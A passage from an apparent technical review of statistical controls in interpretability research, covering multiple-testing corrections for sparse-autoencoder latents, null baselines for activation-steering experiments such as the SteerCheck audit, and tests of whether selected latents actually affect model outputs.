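Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this kind of flexibility on a larger scale for circuits, the sets of connections within a network that supposedly produce a behaviour. GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Mahale preregistered the plan and ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many parts it involves.

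Two combinations disagreed 73% of the time. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour is in the early layers, and the second most common was that it is in the late layers. Some of the disagreement was only about circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at location, disagreement fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The circuits contain real information, but one analyst's result is a poor guide to what another would find. The study covers one small model and one task, and directions may be more stable than circuits.

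### When every latent differs a little

Some researchers would object that false positives are the wrong thing to worry about. Positive and negative reviews differ in length, vocabulary, punctuation and the films they discuss. Nearly every latent responds to at least one of these, so the hypothesis that its true average is exactly the same in both groups is almost certainly false, and a test with a large enough sample will reject it.

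Let δ be the true difference in standard deviations and n the number of texts in each group. The test statistic is typically about

z = δ√(n/2).

With a million texts in each group, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations gives z = 7.1, which passes the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 tests. With 50 texts in each group, a difference of half a standard deviation gives z = 2.5, which fails. Ranking latents by corrected p-value would put a trivial latent above a useful one only because its sample was larger.

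Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) is uninformative if every latent has some true difference, because then no discovery can be false. A researcher could declare all 32,768 latents discoveries with an FDR of zero.

One solution is to test against a minimum effect instead of zero. The null hypothesis is then that the difference is no larger than some δ₀, and the statistic is (|d| − δ₀)/SE, where d is the observed difference and SE is its standard error. With 10,000 texts in each group, SE is about 0.014. If δ₀ is 0.2 and the search covers 32,768 latents, a latent needs an observed difference of about 0.27 to pass. More text lowers this threshold toward 0.2 but never below it.

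The example still includes Bonferroni's correction. Without it, a latent would pass with an observed difference of only 0.22, and some latents whose true difference is just under 0.2 would pass by chance. A study of a large dictionary therefore needs both a minimum effect, to exclude trivial differences, and a correction for the number of latents tested.

The scale used to measure an effect has to suit the claim. Suppose one latent fires on 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, while another fires on 0.2% of positive reviews and 0.01% of negative ones. If we count only whether each latent fires, the differences are 0.41 and 0.06 standard deviations, so a minimum effect size of 0.2 standard deviations keeps the common latent and discards the rare one. But the odds of firing are 2.25 times higher in positive reviews for the common latent and 20 times higher for the rare one. The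 rare latent would be the better choice for someone who wants a specific detector of positive reviews.

Ranking latents by odds ratio alone can put ones that rarely fire at the top. A latent that fires on three positive reviews and no negative ones has an infinite odds ratio. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) first tests 16,384 latents of a protein model for significance, controlling the FDR with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. This removes latents with too few firings to judge. It also removes latents that respond mainly to the edges of the protein regions, then ranks the rest by the logarithm of the odds ratio and keeps the top 30. Those 30 odds ratios will still be somewhat exaggerated unless the researcher measures them again on new sequences.

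The weakness of minimum-effect tests is that researchers have to choose δ₀, and a value chosen after seeing the results can include or exclude almost any latent. One defensible choice is the difference the same latents show for an irrelevant concept, such as whether a review has an odd or even number of words. A stricter choice is the difference they show for a rival concept, such as the intensity of the writing.

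### Counting the tests

The number of tests is the number of results the researcher could have reported, not the number in the paper. Suppose someone searches 32,768 latents in each of 12 layers, at three token positions and with four wordings of the prompt. That is 4,718,592 tests, and the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.00000001.

For a normally distributed statistic, correcting for the whole search raises the two-sided threshold only from 4.8 standard errors, for one layer, position and wording, to 5.7. A latent with a strong effect will pass either threshold. The added computation is large mainly for permutation tests of single latents, each of which would need 94 million shuffles.

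The maximum statistic avoids that problem if every shuffle repeats the entire search. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels in every layer, position and wording, and records the single best result. Different wordings of the same review have to keep the same label because they are not independent texts. If the researcher also tuned a probe's penalty or chose the best of several statistics in the real analysis, each shuffle has to repeat those steps.

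Unrecorded choices are harder to count. A researcher might see in a plot that the middle layers look promising and run a single test there. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarizes the "garden of forking paths" argument that the p-value of that single test is invalid because different data would have led to a different test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends fixing the metrics and cutoffs before the analysis and reporting every configuration, including the unfavourable ones.

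Researchers can also run all the reasonable versions of an analysis and publish the full range of results, as Mahale did. This shows how much the known choices matter, but it can miss others. *ForkSCOPE* cites a 2022 study in which many teams analysed the same social science data. The choices the organizers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in the results.

Testing on new data protects against selection effects even when nobody can count the choices made during the search. A researcher can explore freely on one set of texts, pick a latent, layer, position and prompt, and then run one test on texts that played no part in the search. That test needs no correction for the 4.7 million earlier ones. If eight candidates survive the exploration, the researcher corrects for eight tests. *Refit the Probe* (2026) planned its main analysis around eight ablation tests. With 500 random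 draws per test, its smallest possible p-value after Holm's correction was 8/501, or 0.016, so a modest number of draws was enough to get below the usual 0.05 threshold.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, split their data, using 7,063 prompts to select latents with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and another 1,755 to measure the effects of intervening on them.

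A held-out test can miss a false discovery if its texts are too similar to those used in the search. If a researcher generates all the prompts from a few templates and splits them at random, the same templates will appear in both sets. A latent that responds to a quirk of one template will then pass the held-out test as easily as it passed the search. Assigning each template to only one set prevents this, but leaves fewer independent units for the final test.

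## Steering compared with random and shuffled directions

Steering tests whether a network uses a direction, which accurate decoding does not show, by changing the activations along that direction and measuring the output. A large enough change along almost any direction alters a language model's output, so steering experiments also need a null baseline.

The most common steering method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which applies the difference of means to n pairs of texts, such as a favourable and an unfavourable version of the same review. The steering direction v is the average of the activation differences within pairs, dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, rescaled to length one. The researcher then adds cv to the activations at one layer, where c sets the strength. The usual control repeats this with isotropic random directions and the same c, so every added vector has the same length.

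A random-direction control can be very easy to beat. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) examined 72 cases in which a perturbed prompt had led a language model to a wrong answer. Moving the activation vector halfway back to its value on the clean prompt improved the right answer's margin by 2.153, while random pushes of the same length improved it by 0.013. Each correction came from that prompt's own clean version, so it was almost certain to do better than a random vector. The result shows that the direction of the push mattered, but it doesn't show that the 72 cases share a meaningful direction.

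### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

Changing a network's activations by the same distance in two directions can affect its output by very different amounts, because later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions far more than moving them the same distance in an isotropic random direction, and he called the SAE's errors "pathological". Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with covariance-matched directions. At equal length, these changed the output more than isotropic ones did, and generally about as much as the SAE's errors, although the gap varied between layers. Much of the apparent pathology therefore came from using isotropic directions, which were a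 weak control.

A more direct solution is to equalize the disturbance itself. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before steering, p₀, and after it, p_c:

κ = average over neutral prompts of Σ_y p₀(y) log(p₀(y)/p_c(y)).

The neutral prompts are unrelated to the concept, and κ is zero if steering doesn't change the model's predictions on them. The researcher adjusts c separately for each direction until all the directions have the same κ.

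A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next word and then converts the logits to probabilities. If steering changes the logit of word y by δ_y, the divergence equals log E[e^δ] − E[δ], where E is an average weighted by the unsteered probabilities. When the changes are small, this is about half the variance of δ, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) also notes. With two equally likely words, raising one logit by 0.2 gives a variance of 0.01 and a divergence of about 0.005. Raising both logits by 0.2 gives a divergence of zero, because the probabilities stay the same.

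A small push changes every logit in proportion to c, so the variance grows with c²:

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv.

The matrix F, the Fisher information, describes how strongly the output responds to movement along each direction. Meanwhile, a behaviour score s changes by about c(v·g), where g is the gradient of s. Solving the first formula for c and substituting it gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·g)/√(vᵀFv).

Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for one direction and 0.04 for another. At equal length, the first causes 100 times as much divergence, so at equal κ the second can be ten times as long. A control should use equal κ to compare how well each direction moves the behaviour for the disturbance it causes.

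The formula for κ is accurate only near the starting point. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared it with measured divergences in 11 models and found a median ratio of 1.000 for local changes. For stronger pushes, researchers have to find the right c by trial. They can also measure side effects differently. *FishBack* (2026), for example, excludes the words that express the concept and measures the divergence among the rest.

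KL matching is also useful for comparing real directions with each other. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a series of directions running from a probe to a plain difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe in the series steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference of means at the same κ. High decoding accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a direction steers.

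Sadeghi and Becker also steered three models towards saying "I don't know" on factual questions. On questions that the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for a random direction with the same κ. These differences are large, but a single random direction does not provide a null distribution. The random direction also affected inconsistent answers more than consistent ones, so that pattern is not specific to the steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker caution that equal divergence on neutral text need not mean equal disruption of the task.

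### The SteerCheck audit

Luo and colleagues based their August 2026 SteerCheck audit on KL matching. They built a CAA direction against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They scored behaviour as the difference in logits between two offered answers, averaged over 128 questions. For every direction, they chose the strength c so that κ fell between 0.09 and 0.11. They used only neutral prompts to choose it, so they could not tune the strength to the result.

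The real direction raised the score by 4.23. Luo and colleagues compared this with 960 interventions, 320 from each of three null families: isotropic directions, random directions within the top eight principal axes, and sign-randomized directions, for which each pair's difference is reversed with probability 1/2.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the real direction | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Draws with cosine above 0.5 |
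|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Principal axes | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

At the required threshold of 0.01, the direction passed against the first two families but narrowly failed against the third, where four draws beat it and at most two were allowed. It would have passed against all three at a threshold of 0.05. The four draws had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the direction, so they were close to being copies of it.

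The audit also required good results on the questions where steering worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 individual effects was −1.50, which was not unusual in any of the three families (adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97). The direction therefore failed the audit as a whole. Luo and colleagues had not measured the statistical power of this second requirement, so failing it is weak evidence that the direction harms some answers more than a random one would.

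The isotropic null directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, so a typical disturbance of this strength produces about a quarter (26.5%) of the real direction's effect. The small-step formula predicts an average of zero, because v and −v are equally likely and have opposite effects under that formula. Directions with a cosine near 0.30 with the real direction produced 73% of its effect, and those near 0.90 produced 97%. The exact opposite of the real direction lowered the score by 3.90. The sign of the direction clearly matters, but many fairly different directions steer nearly as well as the real one.

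### Why more pairs do not remove the resemblance

Flipping signs at random tends to cancel more of what the pairs have in common as the number of pairs grows, but the researcher undoes this improvement by scaling the shuffled vector back up to full strength.

Let u be the real direction, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the part of pair i's difference that lies along it. The shuffled average is (1/n)Σεᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its component along u is (1/n)Σεᵢpᵢ. The signs are independent, so this has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. By the same reasoning, the length of the whole shuffled vector is typically rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The cosine between the shuffled and real directions is the ratio of the two, so √n cancels:

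standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(pᵢ)/rms(‖dᵢ‖).

Suppose every difference has length 1 and is the sum of a shared component of length 0.6 and a remainder of length 0.8, with each remainder perpendicular to the shared component and to the other remainders. With 100 pairs, the shuffled average typically has length 0.06 along the shared component and 0.08 perpendicular to it. With 10,000 pairs, these lengths are 0.006 and 0.008. The average is ten times shorter, but its cosine with the shared component is about 0.6 in both cases.

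For the sycophancy direction, A was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577. Luo and colleagues then simulated the shuffling for 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. The standard deviations ranged from 0.440 to 0.921 and correlated with A at 0.979. All the models came from two related Qwen series, so the typical amount of leakage in other models is unknown, but the derivation does not depend on the model.

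Leakage is worst when the pairs agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that the differences for individual pairs have similar lengths across datasets, but their averages have very different lengths because the differences largely cancel in some datasets. When the differences cancel little, A is close to 1 and most shuffled directions nearly coincide with the real direction or its opposite. A researcher with very consistent pairs will therefore find it hard to beat this null by a wide margin.

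### A valid test that cannot tell similar directions apart

Even if leakage makes the shuffled directions closely resemble the real one, the sign-flip test gives a valid p-value as long as the two members of each pair are interchangeable when the claimed link is absent.

Leakage limits what the test can detect. About 15 of the 320 sign-randomized directions had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the real direction. To pass at 0.01, the real direction had to outscore nearly all of these close copies, which had almost the same effect. A close copy of a sentiment direction is also a sentiment direction, so scoring below one is not evidence that the real direction fails to encode sentiment.

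Luo and colleagues checked the sensitivity of their audit with artificial directions that had a known cosine with the gradient g. With 100 draws per family and the 95th percentile as the cutoff, the audit detected a cosine of 0.20 but not one of 0.15. The real direction's cosine was 0.154, so an artificial direction about as well aligned would have failed even this more lenient version of the test.

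Positive controls on new behaviours used 512 test items and 999 draws per family. A direction for continuing English text in French passed every requirement in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with average effects of 12.5 and 1.23 respectively. A direction for less toxic text, included as a harder comparison, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

However, the positive controls used a different shuffle, which reversed exactly eight pairs in every block of 16. This completely cancels any component that all 16 differences share, so leakage should be much lower than with independent coin tosses. The controls show that a direction can pass the balanced test, but they provide little evidence about the coin-toss test that the sycophancy direction failed. The balanced test is also only approximately valid, because the real labelling is unbalanced and so could never be drawn. None of the three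 passes held up in a sensitivity check that allowed slightly uneven odds between the two signs.

A consistent first word can cause a false positive in a sign-flip test, as can a consistent difference in length. In one set of pairs that Luo and colleagues used, the wanted answer always began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes", so a direction that only promoted the word "No" could beat the null.

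### Shuffled controls that average zero

In a larger study, *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested CAA on seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After choosing layers and strengths on separate data, Raj compared 109 interventions with 20 random directions of equal length, 20 sign-shuffled directions and 20 random directions matched by KL divergence. CAA moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. All three nulls had average effects close to zero, which suggests no leakage, at least on average.

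Symmetric leakage would produce this near-zero average. A coin toss is as likely to give a direction whose cosine with the real one is −0.6 as one whose cosine is 0.6, so the gains from directions that resemble the real one cancel the losses from those that resemble its opposite. The leakage still spreads the individual effects much more widely. Comparing averages therefore cannot detect leakage; detecting it requires examining the extremes of the null distribution.

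Pooled over the four models, CAA exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length null in 96% of the interventions, of the KL-matched null in 84% and of the shuffled null in 72.5%. Close copies of the original direction among the shuffled ones could help explain the lowest rate. With 20 draws, CAA has to exceed practically all of them to pass that percentile, so even one close copy could prevent it. If 4.7% of shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.9 with the original, as in SteerCheck, the chance of at least one such copy in 20 draws would be 1 − 0.953²⁰, or 62%.

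Raj matched the shuffled directions to CAA by length, so they may have disturbed the output more than isotropic ones did, and this probably also explains some of the spread. The lower pass rate against the KL-matched null suggests that disturbance matters. Leakage probably explains much of the rest, since Raj used the same coin-toss procedure, but Raj does not report the cosines. In SteerCheck, the rank correlation between a shuffled direction's cosine and its effect was 0.94, and the same calculation on Raj's data would show whether leakage was responsible there too.

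The isotropic directions had an average effect of zero in Raj's study but not in SteerCheck, possibly because of the scoring. Raj steered both towards and away from each behaviour and counted any intended shift as a gain. A disturbance that always makes an answer more likely would therefore count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, and the two would largely cancel in the average.

### Rival directions

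Random and shuffled vectors cannot show whether a direction for some other concept would work equally well. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* with function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They gave Qwen2.5-7B examples of changing verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B examples of English-to-Spanish translation. They scrambled the answers in the examples and tried to restore the right behaviour by steering.

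In the table, a score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 means as much improvement as copying in the activations from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. All the vectors in a column have the same length.

| Direction | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| The change from scrambled to correct prompt, for the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
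| The average of such changes, from other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| The steering vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| A random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

For Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense steering vector. A researcher who had compared the steering vector only with the random vector would have missed this and concluded that the steering vector was specific to the past tense. The confidence intervals of the two task vectors overlap widely (0.38 to 0.72 and 0.51 to 0.84), so the other task's vector was not demonstrably better. The second and third rows of the table are weaker evidence against specificity, because those directions also come from the past-tense task.

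Llama's vector was much more selective, although it was tested against only one rival task. But its effect does not show that steering recreates the state the model reaches on its own, because the vector was 26 times as long as the typical change between the scrambled and correct prompts. Qwen's was 77 times as long. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to the length of that change, their scores fell to 0.017 and 0.007. The study covers one task per model, and the researchers chose both because steering worked well on them, so it does not establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

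### Mirrored prompts and changed answer encodings

Some rival explanations are general tendencies, such as disagreeing with the user. Luo and colleagues tested for this tendency with 64 facts, each used in one prompt where the user asserts something false and another where the user asserts the truth. A direction that makes a model more accurate should help when the user is wrong and do no harm when the user is right.

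The experiment used two models and two ways of scoring the answers. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests that the model had become more contrary rather than more accurate. In the fourth, the score improved, but accuracy when the user was wrong fell from 79.7% to 78.1%. Human ratings of free-written answers gave a different result for DeepSeek. With steering, it stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong and no less often when the user was right. Qwen improved by only 1.6 points, which was not significant.

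A steering effect can also come from the form of the answer. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built CAA directions from questions that asked whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, always with those options as A, B and C. Steering towards "expected" could therefore mean steering towards the letter C. They kept each direction fixed, assigned the labels to different letters, and measured the push towards the original label and the push towards the original letter. The table gives the average effects in four models, measured in log-likelihood, after subtracting the effects of random vectors of equal length.

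| Labels for A, B and C | Push towards the original letter | Push towards the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original labels, the two explanations predict the same result. The last two rows distinguish them best because every label there has a new letter. In those rows, steering pushed the model away from the intended label on average. Meaning still had some effect, though. If steering had moved only the two original letters, by equal and opposite amounts, the last column would show about −1.5 in those rows.

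The letter effect came from a small part of each direction. Gao and colleagues found the few directions that most affect the logits of the answer letters. The component along these accounted for 15.4% of the steering direction's squared length and 96.3% of its letter effect. Building the direction from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the options, removed 98% of the letter effect but did not strengthen the push towards the intended label.

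These results vary across models and datasets. In a larger test that also varied the symbols and the order of the options, Qwen followed the label more than the letter, while the other three models followed the letter. On a different dataset of social judgements, the average effect followed the label under all five new assignments. Researchers have to run the control for each direction because the outcome is hard to predict.

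Changing the format altogether is a stricter test. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors often lose their effect when they come from prompts in another format, especially multiple choice. Gao and colleagues tested published CAA directions on open questions in two Llama-2 models. The refusal direction, which had strongly favoured refusal in multiple choice, did not increase refusals. The sycophancy direction increased sycophancy, although it had shown no gain in multiple choice. Raj also found that sycophancy steering carried over to free-written answers, but steering towards refusal did not increase refusals, and steering towards or away from hallucination slightly increased hallucination.

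### Controls for a direction and controls for a concept

Showing that a direction matters requires different controls from showing that a concept matters. The first four controls in the table test the claim about the direction, and the last four test the claim about the concept.

| Control | Explanation that a clear pass excludes |
|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal length | Any push of this length works |
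| Random vectors of equal KL divergence | Any push that disturbs unrelated predictions this much works |
| The opposite direction | The effect does not depend on the sign of the push |
| Sign-shuffled pairs | The method gives this effect even when the order within pairs is arbitrary |
| A direction for a rival concept | The rival concept works equally well |
| Mirrored prompts | The direction promotes a general tendency, such as disagreement |
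| Changed answer encodings | The direction promotes a letter or word |
| Free-written answers | The effect exists only in multiple choice |

Sign-shuffled pairs come closest to linking the two claims, because if the real direction beats the shuffled ones, some consistent difference within the pairs matters. That difference may be the concept, the word "No" or the length of the text. If the real direction narrowly fails to beat this null, the result means little without the cosines between the shuffled and real directions.

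If a sentiment direction outperforms a thousand KL-matched random vectors, that is good evidence that it affects the output. To support the claim that sentiment is responsible, the direction also has to outperform directions for likely alternative concepts, such as intensity or politeness, and keep its effect when "positive" is no longer the first option. Each control rules out only the explanation it was designed to test, so the strength of the claim depends on which alternatives were tested.

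## Whether features that pass a null test also affect the model's output

Researchers usually select SAE latents with a test on activations, but a separate test on the output is needed to show whether the model uses them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports both kinds of test on the same latents, and so measures how often latents that pass the activation test also pass the output test.

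The paper defines a rate for each test. The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately meaningless candidates that pass the test on activations. The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates that also pass an independent test of what their label implies. Ideally, the first would be 0 and the second 1.

### Ablating enriched latents

The researchers trained four TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. They split 1,200 Wikipedia passages, using 60% to train the SAEs, 20% to label the latents and 20% to test interventions. They labelled each latent with the next token that had the highest enrichment, which is the token's frequency right after the latent fires divided by its frequency in the text. For example, if "send" makes up 0.1% of the text but follows 5% of a latent's firings, the latent's enrichment for "send" is 50. A latent passed if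 its highest enrichment exceeded 4.

For each SAE, the researchers also scored four nulls: a random direction, the most enriched latent's direction with its coordinates scrambled, that latent's original direction with added noise, and a latent that almost never fired. All 16 nulls failed, but they were easy to reject. The noisy copies had enrichments of 1.0 to 1.2, compared with 137 to 187 for the original latents, so the noise had destroyed nearly all of the signal. Even if the nulls were independent, 16 failures out of 16 would be compatible with a true null acceptance rate of up to 17%.

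The researchers then took the 150 most enriched latents from each SAE and subtracted each one's contribution from the activations on the third part of the text. They compared the rise in prediction loss where the labelled token came next, ΔL_C, with the rise everywhere else, ΔL_other:

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / SE,

where SE is the standard error of the difference. Ablation supported a latent's label if S exceeded 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. Each latent had three controls from the same SAE that fired about as often and as strongly but had different labels.

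Ablation supported 45% of the 405 enriched latents that the researchers could test (95% confidence interval, 29 to 58%), compared with 0.5% of the controls, which were latents that were merely active. Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the enriched latents failed the ablation test, even though the enrichment test had rejected every null.

The contrast is slightly smaller than the 0.5% control rate suggests, because a selected latent had to pass only once, while its controls counted as a pass only if at least two of the three passed. With one control per latent, the rate was 2%, about what would be expected by chance at a threshold of 1.96.

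The researchers changed several parts of their analysis after seeing the first results, including how they defined a concept and the ablation method. These changes did not create the main finding, because the first run had already given 46% against 7%.

### Untestable latents and the positive control

Of the 600 selected latents, 191 could not be tested because their token was too rare in the text reserved for interventions, and another four had no suitable control. Of the 191, 118 were labelled with the same token, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in the labelling text, all in one article, and never in the intervention text.

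Nearly a fifth of the selected latents therefore got their label from one name in one article. A latent that responded to anything else peculiar to that article, such as its subject, could also have a high enrichment for "send". The nulls could not detect this problem, but testing the labels on new articles could. Because the 118 latents are not independent findings, the researchers clustered them by label when they calculated the confidence interval. Counting every untestable latent as a failure would lower the support rate from 45% to 31%.

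Some of the failures might be due to an insensitive test. As a positive control, the researchers ablated the gradient of each labelled token's logit, the direction along which that logit rises fastest. This should harm predictions of that token more than other predictions. The test detected 90% of these directions in the two SAEs for the smaller model. In the larger model, it detected 55% at one layer and 7% at the other, where 93% of the ablations had the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers therefore relied on the control only in the smaller model, where ablation supported 40% of the enriched latents and none of their controls.

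The control is probably at fault in the larger model, because the same test supported 42% of the enriched latents at the layer where it detected only 7% of the gradient directions. Ablating a gradient direction can raise the logit if the activations point the opposite way.

If the test also detected 90% of real effects among latents, the true share in the smaller model would be 0.40/0.90, or about 44%, and missed effects would explain few of the failures. But a gradient direction is the easiest case to detect, so the control doesn't show how many latents with weaker effects the test missed.

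### Adding a latent instead of removing it

The researchers also added each latent's direction where the latent was normally silent, and checked whether this helped the model predict the labelled token.

| | Adding supports the label | Adding does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing supports the label | 162 | 21 | 183 |
| Removing does not | 100 | 122 | 222 |
| Total | 262 | 143 | 405 |

Adding the latent supported 65% of the labels, and at least one of the two interventions, removal or addition, supported 70%. Their results can differ because removal tests whether the output depends on the latent, while addition tests whether the latent can shift the output towards the concept. If ten latents all promote "send", removing one may change little, although adding any of them would make "send" more likely. However, the addition test had no matched controls, so some of its 262 passes may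 be effects that unrelated latents would also produce.

An activation score can also be uninformative because it does not depend on the claim being tested. In another experiment, the researchers fitted a linear map from one Pythia model's activations to another's. They accepted the map if it explained more than half of the variance or if the linear CKA similarity between the two sets of activations exceeded 0.5. Randomly rotating the map lowered its R² from 0.82 to −0.96, but the CKA stayed at 0.61 because its formula does not include the map, so the rotated map still passed. The rule accepted 12 of 20 null cases. The researchers then changed the first model's activations, passed the change through the map to the second model, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. This test accepted the real map in all four pairs of models and rejected every null.

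### Why observed activations do not determine an intervention's effect

Guo and colleagues proved that scores calculated from activations and outputs do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. For example, suppose two reviews have the activation vectors (h₁, h₂) = (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the model's score for "positive" is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The later layers could compute this score as h₁, as h₁ + 5h₂ or as h₁ − 5h₂. All three rules fit both reviews, because h₂ is zero in both. Adding 0.1 to h₂ would change the score by 0, +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the rule. Every correlation, p-value and probe computed from the two reviews is the same under all three rules, so we can't use them to determine even the sign of the effect of changing h₂.

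The general proof works the same way. Let F be the function that turns activations into the output, and let ζ be a vector perpendicular to every difference between observed activation vectors. Adding ζ·(h − h₀) to F, where h₀ is one of the observed vectors, leaves the output on every observed text unchanged. But if an intervention changes the activations by u on average, its effect changes by ζ·u. Unless u is a linear combination of the differences between observed vectors, a suitable ζ can give the effect any value.

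The proof does not mean that the effect is unknowable. A researcher who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of F and estimate the effect as

α = average of Δ(h)·∇F(h),

where Δ(h) is the change that the intervention makes to h. The argument also depends on limited data. Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most 11 prompts, whose activations vary along at most ten dimensions, so nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside the observed variation. Activations from a large and varied set of texts might span the whole space, and then this argument would not apply.

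Correlations can mislead even then, for example when a probe reads a near copy of the coordinate that the later layers use. Guo and colleagues call the resulting error the omitted-variable term, and prove that the gap between a linear probe's prediction and α is made up of exactly three terms, including this one. The second arises when the output is a curved function of the activations, so that the slope across texts differs from the average local slope. The third applies to ablation, where the amount removed varies from text to text and may be largest where the model is most or least sensitive.

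### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Guo and colleagues then ablated latents one at a time in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They predicted the change in the correct answer's log-probability separately from the gradient and from a probe. Among ablations that had some effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the change correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17 to 35%.

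The probe scored worse than a coin toss because predictions of no change counted as wrong. It read only the prompt's last token, and it predicted no change for the many latents that never fire there. In a separate breakdown by latent, Guo and colleagues compared the probe's prediction with α. When neither was negligible, the two had the same sign for 54 to 85% of latents. A probe therefore gives some information about the sign of an effect, but much less than the gradient does.

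The probe also greatly overstated the size of effects. For steering at the last token, α was typically 3 to 5% as large as the probe predicted. The gradient's predictions held for small steering steps and had the right sign for all 380 directions in one test. But the gradient is reliable only for moderate changes. When the step was five times a latent's maximum activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most latents.

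The latents in the ablation test had already passed the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, so controlling the FDR did not ensure that they had specific effects on the output. An FDR guarantee covers associations, not effects, whether the latents come from this procedure or from knockoffs. If a list of 100 latents has an FDR of 5%, about 95 have a real association. If ablation supported 45% of those, about 43 would have a specific effect. Lowering the FDR to 1% would raise that number only to about 45.

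The most significant latents also did not usually have the largest effects. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues ranked latents by the significance statistic and by the gradient, then checked whether each ranking put the latent with the largest steering effect first. With a steering step of one standard deviation, the significance ranking did in 4 of the 28 combinations, about as many as expected from picking at random (3.3), and the gradient ranking did in all 28. With a step equal to the latent's maximum activation, the significance ranking did in 3 and the gradient ranking in 16.

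In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the most significant of 39 latents changed this to 35.3%, while ablating the 23rd most significant raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues picked the example with a rule that required the result to favour the gradient, so it is only an illustration.

Significance tests did better at choosing groups of latents. On held-out prompts, ablating groups chosen by gradient had a larger effect than ablating groups chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations. The gradient-chosen groups also had a larger effect than the FDR-controlled groups in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average advantage included zero once it accounted for the choice of tasks. An FDR-controlled list may therefore be a reasonable source of candidates even if its order does not predict their effects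 well.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap for a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B. They ranked 16,384 latents by alignment with the probe and again by the gradient of the model's true-or-false answer, and the two top-100 lists shared 12 latents. On held-out statements, ablating latents that ranked high on both lists changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for latents aligned only with the probe and 1.0% for random latents, so alignment with the probe did help identify latents that affect the model's answers. The gap between the first two groups was much larger in the main analysis, where the figures were up to 27% and 6%.

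### A label can describe when a latent fires but not what it does

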